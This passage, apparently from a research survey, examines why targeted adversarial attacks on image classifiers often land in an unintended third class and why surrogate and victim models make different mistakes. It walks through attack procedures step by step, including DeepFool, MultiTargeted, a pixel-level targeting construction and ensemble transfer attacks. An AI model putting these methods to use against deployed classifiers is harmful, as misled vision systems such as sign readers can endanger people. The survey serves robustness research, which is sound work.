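| 0 to 1.005 | A |
| 1.005 to 1.34 | B |
| Beyond 1.34 | C |

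*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) describes the same effect in real networks, where a single targeted step works only with the right amount of noise, and too much carries the input out of the target region. The right amount differs between inputs of the same class. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measured the effect on a 56-layer ResNet, using ten-step attacks meant to make it classify CIFAR-10 cats as dogs. The success rate rose with the step size up to 0.015 and then fell, while increasing the number of steps always helped.

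An attack can also miss its target class because the limit on the perturbation is too tight. In the example, an attacker with a limit between 0.56 and 1.001 can push the input out of A but can't reach B by any method. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks suggests that real classifiers have a proportionally similar gap between the perturbation needed to leave a class and the perturbation needed to reach a chosen one.

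Whether an attack inside that gap ends in C depends on its direction. With a limit of 0.95, the step along (1, 0) lands in C, where the logits are 1, 0.95 and 1.025. An ideal search with the margin loss ends at about (0.95, 0.01), exactly on the boundary between A and C, with B's logit slightly lower, so the smallest rounding error decides the label. As the limit grows, that end point moves along the A–C boundary to the triple junction and then into B. With a limit below 0.933, the same search stays in A, even though C's region is closer than 0.933 in another direction.

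Finally, the line the attacker searches may not pass through the target region, as Liu and colleagues concluded from the few labels in their ImageNet planes. In that case, changing the length of the step doesn't help, but changing its direction may.

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

An untargeted attacker can avoid the trouble at (1, 0) by heading for whichever boundary is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an attack:

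1. For each wrong class k, compute how far its logit trails the source's, and the gradient of the difference between the two logits.
2. Divide the first by the length of the second. This is the distance to the tie with class k if the network were linear.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance and move straight to that tie.
4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02, to make sure that it crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it.

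In the example, the input is 1 from the boundary with B and 0.56 from the boundary with C. DeepFool therefore moves it toward C, to (0.336, −0.448), where A and C both have a logit of 1 and B has 0.336. Moving it 2% farther puts it just inside C.

If the classifier is linear, no other class can overtake the source class on the straight path to the nearest tie. If some class k scored higher than the source at that tie, the path would already have crossed a tie between k and the source, which contradicts the first tie being the nearest. A targeted attack has no such guarantee, because the tie between the source and the target may not be the nearest.

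In a deep network the distances are only estimates. DeepFool chooses a target class again at every step, so it may move toward one class at first and another later, and it stops as soon as the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that it may not find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but it comes much closer than a single step along the sign of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for single steps just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

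DeepFool's result helps judge a target class. If it finds C at a distance of 0.56 and the attacker wants B, a badly aimed attack may well end in C.

### Trying every class in turn

Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted, runs one search per wrong class. The search for class t raises zₜ minus the source's logit. They proved that for a linear classifier and a convex set of allowed changes, this always finds the best attack if there is at least one run per wrong class. The ordinary search has no such guarantee. In a million random three-class linear problems with one input value, it found a mistake in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in only 92.39% of those where just one wrong class could beat the source.

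For deep networks the guarantee no longer holds, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which the ordinary search does better. In practice, however, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of a robust MNIST model to 88.36%, which put it first on that model's public leaderboard.

Despite its name, MultiTargeted is an untargeted attack, and its loss is the one that leads to C in the worked example. The search for B changes only x₁ and ends in C, at (1.118, 0). The search for C moves along (1.5, −2) and also ends in C. Both count as successes. If zₜ exceeds the source's logit and t still isn't the label, some third class must have an even higher logit, so the classifier has still been fooled. But someone who read the results as a list of reachable classes would conclude that B was out of reach, although (1.1, 0.2) is in B and within the limit.

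To save time, Gowal and colleagues suggest trying only the wrong classes with the highest logits at the clean input. In the example, that leaves only the search for B. It succeeds by landing in C, the class with the lowest logit.

### Can an attacker always reach the chosen class?

With a thousand classes, a targeted attack has to keep 998 other wrong classes below the target, which sounds far harder than keeping one below it. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, two years before the dimpled manifold model, argued that an attacker can do it by changing about as many input values as there are classes. Call that number m. The argument constructs an attack:

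1. Take the picture to be attacked and any picture that the network assigns to the target class. Record the m logits of each.
2. Draw a straight line between the two pictures. In a ReLU network, the logits along this line form a path of straight segments from the first set to the second.
3. Choose m pixels of the first picture and freeze all the others.
4. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the m logits depend linearly on the m pixels. Unless the equations happen to be degenerate, there is exactly one way to change the pixels so that the logits follow the path.
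5. When a ReLU switches, compute the new linear relation and carry on with the same pixels.

At the end, the first picture has exactly the same logits as the second, so it gets the target label and cannot land in a third class. The number of changed pixels stays at m, however often the attacker changes the chosen pixels.

In the worked example, an attacker can control both of the differences that determine whether B wins, B − A and B − C, because there are two input values to adjust. For B to exceed both A and C by exactly 1, the input must satisfy x₁ − 1 = 1 and 0.4 − 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, which gives (2, 0.8). That input is in B's region, but its distance from the clean input is 2.15, nearly twice the limit.

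The construction can break down if, after a ReLU switches, the new relation points straight back across the switch and the search gets stuck. Shamir and colleagues avoid this by using one extra pixel, which gives the search some choice of direction. The search can also take ever smaller steps towards a point short of its goal. They couldn't rule this out in theory, but random restarts overcame it in their experiment.

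Shamir and colleagues tested the method on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. The search found nothing when it used 10 of the 784 pixels in a picture. With 11, the ones that varied most across the training images, it changed a 7 into each of the other nine digits. When the target was a 3, all ten logits matched those of the target picture to two decimal places. They ran the search 1,000 times, and many runs failed.

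This is evidence that changing one small set of pixels can be enough to reach every target class, but we can infer little from it about changes that are small in the usual sense. The argument allows a pixel to change by any amount, even beyond pure black or white, and it works only for L0, the number of changed values. Many tiny changes to the same 11 pixels may add up to a large L2 distance. Shamir and colleagues also predict that adversarial training won't remove these examples, since the network stays piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. That is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training moves boundaries much farther away in L2 distance, because a class can be reachable by changing few pixels and still lie outside an attacker's L2 limit.

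### How often does it happen?

Strong targeted attacks on undefended models almost never fail when the attacker has full access to the model, so third-class landings might seem to be a problem only for careless attackers. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks reached the target every time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested two simpler attacks, one with a single step along the sign of the gradient and one with repeated small steps:

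| Images | Target | Single step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Average | 42% | 100% |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 51% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Average | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0% | 98% |

Carlini and Wagner tried many lengths for the single step and counted a failure only if none of them produced the target label. For an average ImageNet target, the step failed 98% of the time, meaning that no tested point along its direction was in the target region.

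Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern on 18 ImageNet models in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. Single-step attacks aimed at a random target class succeeded less than 3% of the time on every model and at every step size. Larger steps made targeted attacks less successful but untargeted attacks more successful. Attacks that repeated the step ten times had a good success rate on all the models, and the strongest attacks came close to 100%.

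So the objection holds for repeated steps on an undefended model with a generous limit, and single steps are a different matter. The failures in these tables include inputs that never left the source class as well as those that reached a third one, so 98% is an upper limit on third-class landings, not an estimate. Still, a larger step that more often fools the network and less often hits the target is what one would expect if many of the misses ended in third classes. (The untargeted steps went in a different direction, so subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't give the share.)

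The most direct report comes from a team in a 2017 contest that randomly altered the image during the search to try to make its attacks more robust. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that these alterations severely reduced targeted success even on the model under attack, to which the team had full access. The classifier typically chose a third class, neither the correct one nor the target, though the team's account gives no percentage. A likely reason is that the perturbation had to work for many versions of the image at once, which left less room to keep the scores of all other classes down.

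Success rates can hide third classes in other ways too. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes an attack that repeatedly pushes a picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and reports that more than 99% of the results are misclassified. That figure counts every wrong label, not only the target. An attack can also be counted as a failure even though it reaches the target class. When Su and colleagues required the target's logit to exceed the runner-up's by 40, success on one small network fell almost to zero, although that network was among the easiest to fool. Its logits may not spread that far apart, and some of those failures may have carried the target label.

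The near-perfect success rates also depend on setting no fixed limit on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change had to be. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports close to 100% success, even on defended models, for attacks that look for the smallest change in L1 (the sum of all changes) or L0. Such results show that the search can reach the target region, but the change required may be larger than a real attacker can use.

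When the size of the perturbation is limited, many inputs to a robust model stay in the source class. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, 44% of pictures kept the right label even under Gowal and colleagues' untargeted search. A targeted attack with the same limit would probably also fail to change the label of most of those pictures. It is more likely to end in a third class on the other 56%, some of which the model mislabels even without an attack. Each of these pictures can get some wrong label within the limit, but that label may not be the one the attacker chose.

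## Why do two models put the same adversarial input in different wrong classes?

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can correct a search that drifts into a third class. If the attacker crafts the input on a surrogate model instead, they can't make this correction for the victim model, which may put the input in a different wrong class than the surrogate does.

### Three outcomes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, define these outcomes for a surrogate F₁, a victim F₂, a clean image x of class y and its adversarial version x′. They count an image only if both models label it correctly and its adversarial version fools the surrogate. In symbols, F₁(x) = F₂(x) = y, and F₁(x′) = y₁ for some wrong class y₁. The victim then

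- is unfooled if F₂(x′) = y;
- makes the same mistake if F₂(x′) = y₁;
- makes a different mistake if F₂(x′) is neither y nor y₁.

Each outcome's share of the counted examples is a ratio, and the three ratios add up to 1. Most studies report only the fooled ratio, which combines same and different mistakes. Suppose 100 examples fool the surrogate, and the victim gets 40 of them right, makes the same mistake as the surrogate on 45, and makes a different mistake on 15. The fooled ratio is 60%. Different mistakes make up 15% of all the examples but 25% of the 60 that fool both models. These two percentages can move in opposite directions when the attack changes.

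The class y₁ need not be the attacker's target. If an attack aimed at "dog" makes both models answer "frog", it counts as a "same mistake", even though "frog" is a third class. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, use a stricter definition that requires the surrogate to give the target label. If the victim then puts the input in a third class, neither the target nor the correct one, they call the result untargeted transfer, although the attack had a target.

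### Often fooled, rarely into the target class

Liu and colleagues published the first large study of whether target labels transfer between ImageNet networks. They took 100 photographs that all five of their networks labelled correctly, and for each they hand-picked a target class far in meaning from the true one. They then optimised each image against one network for 100 steps. This typically changed each colour value by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, far more than most of the attacks described so far.

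The network used to make the images gave all of them the target label. The other four networks gave that label to only 0% to 4% of the images, and to no more than 5% even after the typical change was raised to about 31 steps.

Untargeted examples of the original size fooled another network much more often, in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. For the examples made on VGG-16, Liu and colleagues also checked how often two networks that both mislabelled an image gave it the same wrong label. The rate ranged from 12.8% to 40.0%. VGG-16 agreed with each of the other networks 17% to 23% of the time. The highest rate was between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, neither of which was used to make the examples.

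Two networks that picked wrong labels at random from 999 would agree about 0.1% of the time, so even the lowest figure is more than a hundred times chance. But every pair also disagreed about the wrong label in at least 60% of their joint errors. (With only 100 images, small differences between pairs mean little.)

The match rates for targeted attacks don't show whether the images that missed the target kept their correct label or landed in a third class. A test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, suggests that many landed in a third class. Of 100 targeted images made on VGG-16, 57 got labels unrelated to the true class, but only 2 got labels close to the target, so about 55 matched neither. Liu and colleagues judged closeness by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

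### Networks that are almost the same

If different mistakes come from differences between models, they should become rarer as the models become more alike. Waseda and colleagues tested this on three ten-class image datasets, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They used small fully connected and convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 for the other two.

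Waseda and colleagues trained every design three times, twice from the same initial weights and once from different ones. Two networks with the same design and initial weights differ only because of chance events in training, such as the order of the images. They also used earlier versions of the surrogate as victims, so in some pairs both models were the same network at different points in its training.

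The attacks used 2,000 test images that all the networks labelled correctly, and took either one gradient step or ten steps of PGD. Each attack was run both without a target class and with a random one. The L2 limit on the perturbation was 1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5 for STL-10.

To measure how similar two networks were, they moved 1,000 images along the surrogate's gradient and recorded the distance d at which each network's label changed. The measure is the average of |d(F₁, x) − d(F₂, x)| over the images. It is zero if, for every image, the two networks' boundaries are the same distance away in that direction.

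Most of the fooled victim models made the same mistake as the surrogate. Same mistakes became less common as the boundary distances diverged (correlations below −0.90) and more common as the fooled ratio rose (correlations above 0.99). The second relationship is partly automatic because same mistakes make up most of the fooled ratio.

Even very similar networks sometimes put the same adversarial input in different wrong classes. For single-step targeted attacks on STL-10, these different mistakes made up about 20% of the counted examples between networks with the same design and initial weights. They also occurred between a network and its own earlier versions.

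Stronger attacks didn't remove different mistakes either. On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations made both models choose the same wrong class more often, but the share of inputs they put in different wrong classes stayed about the same or rose. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for the smallest change that works, hardly transferred. Their examples usually failed to fool even the same surrogate at epoch 80 of its 100-epoch training. This makes sense because the examples lie just across a boundary, so a tiny shift in it can put them back in the source class.

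With more classes, two models also have more ways to disagree. Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. In targeted attacks from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, only 6.0% to 9.8% of the images that VGG-16 got wrong landed in the same wrong class for both models. Chance alone would give 1%. The models made the same mistake much more often under untargeted attacks.

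When the two networks made different mistakes after a single untargeted step, they often chose different variants from the same manufacturer. After a targeted step, they more often disagreed about the manufacturer too. Waseda and colleagues suggest that aiming at a specific class forces an attack to rely on patterns that only the surrogate uses, but they concede that the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks is not fully understood.

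### Do the boundaries line up?

Liu and colleagues attribute transfer to the alignment of the five networks' decision boundaries in their cross-sections. An input that leaves the correct class's region on one network usually leaves it on the others too, but they may assign it to a different wrong class.

The victim repeats the surrogate's mistake only if the boundaries between the wrong classes also line up. Suppose the edge of the cat region is in the same place on both models, but the victim's dog–frog boundary is shifted a little towards dog. The surrogate classifies an input between the two dog–frog boundaries as a dog, while the victim classifies it as a frog. One plausible reason for such shifts is that the training data near a cat picture include other cats but few or no dogs and frogs, so training does little to constrain the dog–frog boundary there.

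The cross-sections that Waseda and colleagues drew around CIFAR-10 images fit this account. The area where both models put inputs in the same wrong class was larger when the surrogate's and victim's nearest boundaries were at similar distances along the surrogate's gradient. But the cross-sections also had an area where the two models put inputs in different wrong classes, even when the victim was the surrogate from 20 epochs earlier in training.

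Different mistakes did not become rarer with a larger perturbation, which is only weak evidence that small shifts in the boundaries aren't the whole explanation. If they were, a larger perturbation should carry the input out of the strip and deeper into the dog region on both models, so the models should disagree less often. But a larger perturbation also fools victim models that classified the input correctly under the smaller one, and their new mistakes may replace those that disappeared.

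Alignment is also more a description than a cause, because it doesn't explain why networks with different designs and almost perpendicular gradients have their boundaries in the same places.

### Features of two classes in one picture

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

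- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ, so that its sign tends to match the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average is still positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image.
- A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but the attacker can remove or reverse its link with the label.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. To test whether non-robust features really carry information, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment:

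1. Take each training image, choose a random target class and perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network gives it that label.
2. Relabel the image with the target class. A person would now see a dog, say, with the label "cat".
3. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
4. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. The training labels would have looked wrong to a person, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

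This would explain why victim models make the same mistakes as a surrogate. Two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that adds dog features pushes both towards classifying the image as a dog. Ilyas and colleagues found support for this when they trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images.

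Waseda and colleagues extended the idea to different mistakes. A perturbation can contain features of several classes, and networks may give them different weights. Suppose an attack adds a dog pattern and a frog pattern of equal strength to a cat picture, and the cat logit stays at 2.5. Each unit of strength adds 3 to the surrogate's dog logit and 2 to its frog logit, and the victim responds the other way round:

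| Model | Strength of both patterns | Cat | Dog | Frog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | dog |
| Victim | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | frog |
| Surrogate | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 | dog |
| Victim | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 | frog |

Doubling the perturbation makes both models more confident but doesn't bring their predictions closer together. This fits the finding that larger perturbations don't reduce the share of mistakes that differ between models.

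Waseda and colleagues also worked out a case with two classes and, for example, 1,000 weak features. One classifier's weights rise from 1 to 1,000 across the features, and the other's fall from 1,000 to 1. Both are over 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses the first 500 features, the classifier that puts little weight on them is still right more than 90% of the time, while the other is right less than 10%. This shows how an attack can fool one model and not the other, but the two models can't make different mistakes on the same input because there is only one wrong class.

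### The relabelling experiment

Waseda and colleagues adapted Ilyas and colleagues' experiment to show that one image can contain features of two wrong classes. They chose two random target classes for each training image and minimised the sum of two networks' losses, so that the first network would classify the image as one target class and the second as the other.

An attacker with access to both networks could easily perturb an image so that each network put it in a different wrong class of the attacker's choice. On CIFAR-10, this worked for 95.4% of the images when the networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, and for 92.0% even when they were two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights.

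They then made two copies of the perturbed training set. In one, each image had the class meant for the first network as its label, and in the other, the class meant for the second. They trained new networks on each copy and tested them on ordinary images. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Attacked networks | Labels in the new training set | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Targets for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
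| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Targets for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Targets for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Targets for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | Targets for the first | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | Targets for the second | 11.0% | 73.1% |

In most cases, networks learned something useful from either set of labels, so the same images must have contained features of both target classes. The result was the same on Fashion-MNIST (62% to 83% accuracy) and STL-10 (19% to 57%).

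The 10.2% is an exception. Waseda and colleagues write that every accuracy was above the random level of 10%, but with 10,000 test images, chance typically shifts the accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. A ResNet-18 therefore learned nothing measurable from the classes meant for the VGG-16, and the 11.0% in the last row is hardly better. The researchers searched for the best training settings in each case, so a badly chosen setting probably isn't to blame.

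A new VGG-16 reached 71.0% and 73.1% with the same labels, so the features were present. The ResNet-18 may not use them, which would be an example of the difference that Waseda and colleagues propose. But a ResNet-18 did learn from the targets for the first of the two VGG-16s, so ResNet-18s aren't generally unable to use VGG-16's features. Training may also have failed for an unrelated reason.

A larger gap in the argument is that the attack was designed to put features of two classes into each image. The experiment shows that such images can cause different mistakes, but not that ordinary attacks transfer badly for the same reason. A more direct test would take different mistakes caused by ordinary attacks and check whether new networks can learn from the victim model's wrong labels. Waseda and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features cause all same and different mistakes.

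### Objections to the feature account

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no features that other networks can use. The attack that produces them is designed to fool one ResNet-18 without fooling ten others. It lowers the first network's loss for the target class while also lowering the other ten networks' average loss for the correct class.

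On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, this attack reached its target class on the first network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained ResNet-18, it reached the same target 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran also trained a network on the attack's images, using the target classes as labels. That network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the PGD images.

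Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They also argued that the result strengthens their case, since the examples that don't transfer are also the ones a new network can't learn from. That seems right about transfer. But it also means that an attack may rely partly on shared features and partly on quirks of the surrogate, and the quirks don't help push the victim model towards the target class.

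*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) questions how much of the relabelled networks' accuracy comes from non-robust features. The perturbations may contain faint traces of the target class's robust features, and Goh found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Non-robust features would still explain most of the accuracy, but Waseda and colleagues' experiment uses random labels in the same way, so robust features may have leaked into its perturbations too.

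Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one kind of training. They took non-robust features from a network trained on labelled images and tested whether three kinds of training without labels could use them: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the non-robust features gave only 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, compared with 79% for robust features.

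They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even if both were ResNet-50s. Two models may therefore disagree about an adversarial input more because of how they were trained than because of their design. Adversarial examples can still transfer between differently trained networks, however. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes an attack based on the features of a transformer trained without labels, and reports that it transfers better than earlier attacks to most of the networks tested.

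These objections limit what the word "feature" can mean, but they do less to weaken the explanation of why two networks make different mistakes. That explanation only requires the networks to rely on some of the same patterns in a perturbation and weigh them differently. The patterns don't have to be useful for every kind of training. The feature account is also compatible with the boundary account, because networks that rely on similar patterns will tend to have similar boundaries.

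### Attacking several networks at once

If a perturbation misses its target on the victim because it relies on the surrogate's quirks, an attack on several surrogates at once should do better. Liu and colleagues tried this before anyone had proposed the feature account. Their ensemble attack averages the probabilities that k networks give the target class and minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ),

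where pᵢ is network i's probability for the target and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They attacked four of their five networks with equal weights and tried the results on the fifth:

| Held-out network | Target label | Target among the five highest |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% |

The changes, about 30 steps per colour value, were larger than in the main single-network test, but single-network attacks of that size matched the target at most 5% of the time. The ResNets were probably easier to attack because the ensemble always contained the other two ResNets, whereas it contained no relative of VGG-16 or GoogLeNet.

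The last column shows that many attacks came close to succeeding. On ResNet-152, the target had one of the five highest scores for 87% of the images but the highest score for only 38%. For nearly half the images, then, the target ranked between second and fifth, and the top class could be the source or a third class.

Even the networks in the ensemble gave the target label for between 63% and 99% of the images, not all of them, because the attacker's loss depends on the target's average probability across the networks and doesn't require every network to agree. If three of the four networks give the target a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is still 0.74. The fourth network can therefore put the input in a third class while raising the loss only slightly.

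Clarifai gave 76% of the ensemble's targeted images labels unrelated to the true class, and 18% labels close to the target. For VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Even with the ensemble, more than half of the images got labels that were neither correct nor close to the target.

Waseda and colleagues ran a smaller test that separates the outcomes. They made targeted attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, then repeated them with DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate. Both attacks used the same target for each image:

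| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 unfooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different mistakes | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same mistake | 426 | 842 |

With the ensemble attack, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% of the images that fooled ResNet-18. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the ensemble reduces different mistakes because their number fell from 250 to 216, but the attack also fooled ResNet-18 on fewer images, 3,012 instead of 4,586.

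Among images that fooled both networks, the share put in different wrong classes fell from 37% to 20%, so when the victim, VGG-16, was wrong, it was more likely to agree with the surrogate. Different mistakes still rose slightly as a share of the surrogate's errors, because VGG-16 was wrong on 35% of those images instead of 15%. The ensemble therefore helps an attacker who wants a particular label, although slightly more of the successful attacks on the surrogate land in a third class on VGG-16.

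The 3,012 images on which the ensemble attack fooled ResNet-18 may be easier to attack than the rest, which would also raise the victim's error rate and weaken the comparison. Comparing the two attacks only on images where both succeeded would remove this problem.

Ensemble attacks are still effective against recent networks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, an ensemble attack fooled unseen models 92.3% of the time, compared with 80.5% to 81.4% for the six other methods tested.

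### One dog for another

When the victim model picks a different wrong class, the mistake is often mild. Ozbulak and colleagues examined where adversarial examples land among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They started with 19,025 images that seven networks all labelled correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional, from the early AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two were vision transformers. Using PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, they produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another. Since target labels rarely transfer on ImageNet, most of these examples probably landed in a third class.

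Of all these examples, 71.1% landed in one of the victim's five most likely classes for the clean image. One of those five is the correct class, so each of these examples landed in one of only four wrong classes. A random pick among the 999 wrong classes would land there 0.4% of the time. The top two wrong classes alone account for 59.6% of all the examples. The rate was similar for both attacks, 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. So although the attacker didn't choose the third class, someone with the victim's scores for the clean image could often have predicted it.

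ImageNet also groups its classes into categories, which makes it possible to check whether the wrong class is related to the right one:

| Category of the clean image | Classes | Landed in the same category | Expected by chance | Landed in the victim's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
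| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% | 72.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Attacked images are more likely to stay in their category when it is large, but images of canines, birds and felines did so far more often than chance would predict. Almost no images of mechanisms stayed in their category, yet nearly two-thirds landed in the victim model's top five classes. The category probably groups objects by function, while the networks group them by appearance, so an official list of related classes is an imperfect guide to which class an attacked image will land in.

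Ozbulak and colleagues stopped each attack once the image had become adversarial, which favours the classes closest to the clean image. This may partly explain why the adversarial images tended to land in nearby classes.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used a large PGD limit of 38/255, almost five times the usual 8/255. In Liu and colleagues' tests, random noise with a typical change of about 37/255 made the five networks mislabel 33% to 64% of the images. Some of the confusion between similar breeds may therefore come from damage to the picture. A comparison with random noise of the same size would make Ozbulak and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

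Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many of these errors are plausible misclassifications and shouldn't count as much as a misread road sign. They question whether mistaking one brown dog for another is a security failure. That depends on how the label is used. Confusing two breeds doesn't matter if a program only checks whether a picture shows a dog, but even an understandable mistake matters if the program uses the breed to choose a medicine or enforce a ban.

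Similar classes can also have very different consequences. A 30 km/h sign looks much like an 80 km/h sign, and any sensible hierarchy would place their classes close together, but confusing them could kill someone. An attacker who only wants to avoid detection may succeed even with a distant third class, as long as the system doesn't treat it as a threat.

Counting every wrong label as a successful attack overstates the danger in some applications, and excusing every mistake between similar classes understates it in others. A better measure would assign a severity to each pair of true and predicted classes and report an attack's average severity. It should also compare that average with the one for the model's ordinary mistakes, because an attacker gains little power by causing a confusion that often happens anyway.

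### Transformers and image-text models

Attacks made on convolutional networks have long transferred poorly to vision transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, an L∞ limit of 16/255 and, in most tests, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. These are the shares of images that the victims mislabelled after three untargeted attacks:

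| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps (I-FGSM) | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Repeated steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA, a stronger gradient-based attack | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

ViT and Swin are transformers, and all three attacks fooled them less often than they fooled the two convolutional networks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks transferred from the convolutional Inception-v3 to a ViT succeeded much less often than attacks in the opposite direction.

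The gap has narrowed for untargeted attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that changes a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, which tends to produce smooth changes across larger areas. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the method fooled four transformers 86.5% of the time on average.

Reaching a chosen class on a transformer is still much harder. In *AIM* (2025), the best earlier method got the target label on transformers in 5.90% of cases on average, and the new method did so in 24.39%. The 86.5% comes from different attacks, so subtracting either figure from it doesn't give the rate of third-class landings. But if a strong targeted attack fools transformers nearly as often as an untargeted one does, most of its misses must end in a third class.

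Targeted transfer between convolutional networks has also improved since 2016 but is still unreliable. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested attacks with random targets on four convolutional networks and a Swin transformer, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps. In one comparison with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its method raised the average success rate of a popular attack from 25.8% to 36.1%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it raised the success rate of an attack based on cross-entropy from 0.2% to 10.2%.

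Studies disagree on whether using an adversarially trained surrogate helps attacks transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers and found that attacks made on them transferred significantly better than attacks made on ordinarily trained ones. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that such surrogates lowered attack success against an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points, and raised it, by about 6 points, only when the victims were also robust. The two studies used different attacks, which may partly explain the conflict. The *RobustBlack* result fits the feature account better, since a robust surrogate would steer the attack away from the non-robust features an ordinary victim relies on.

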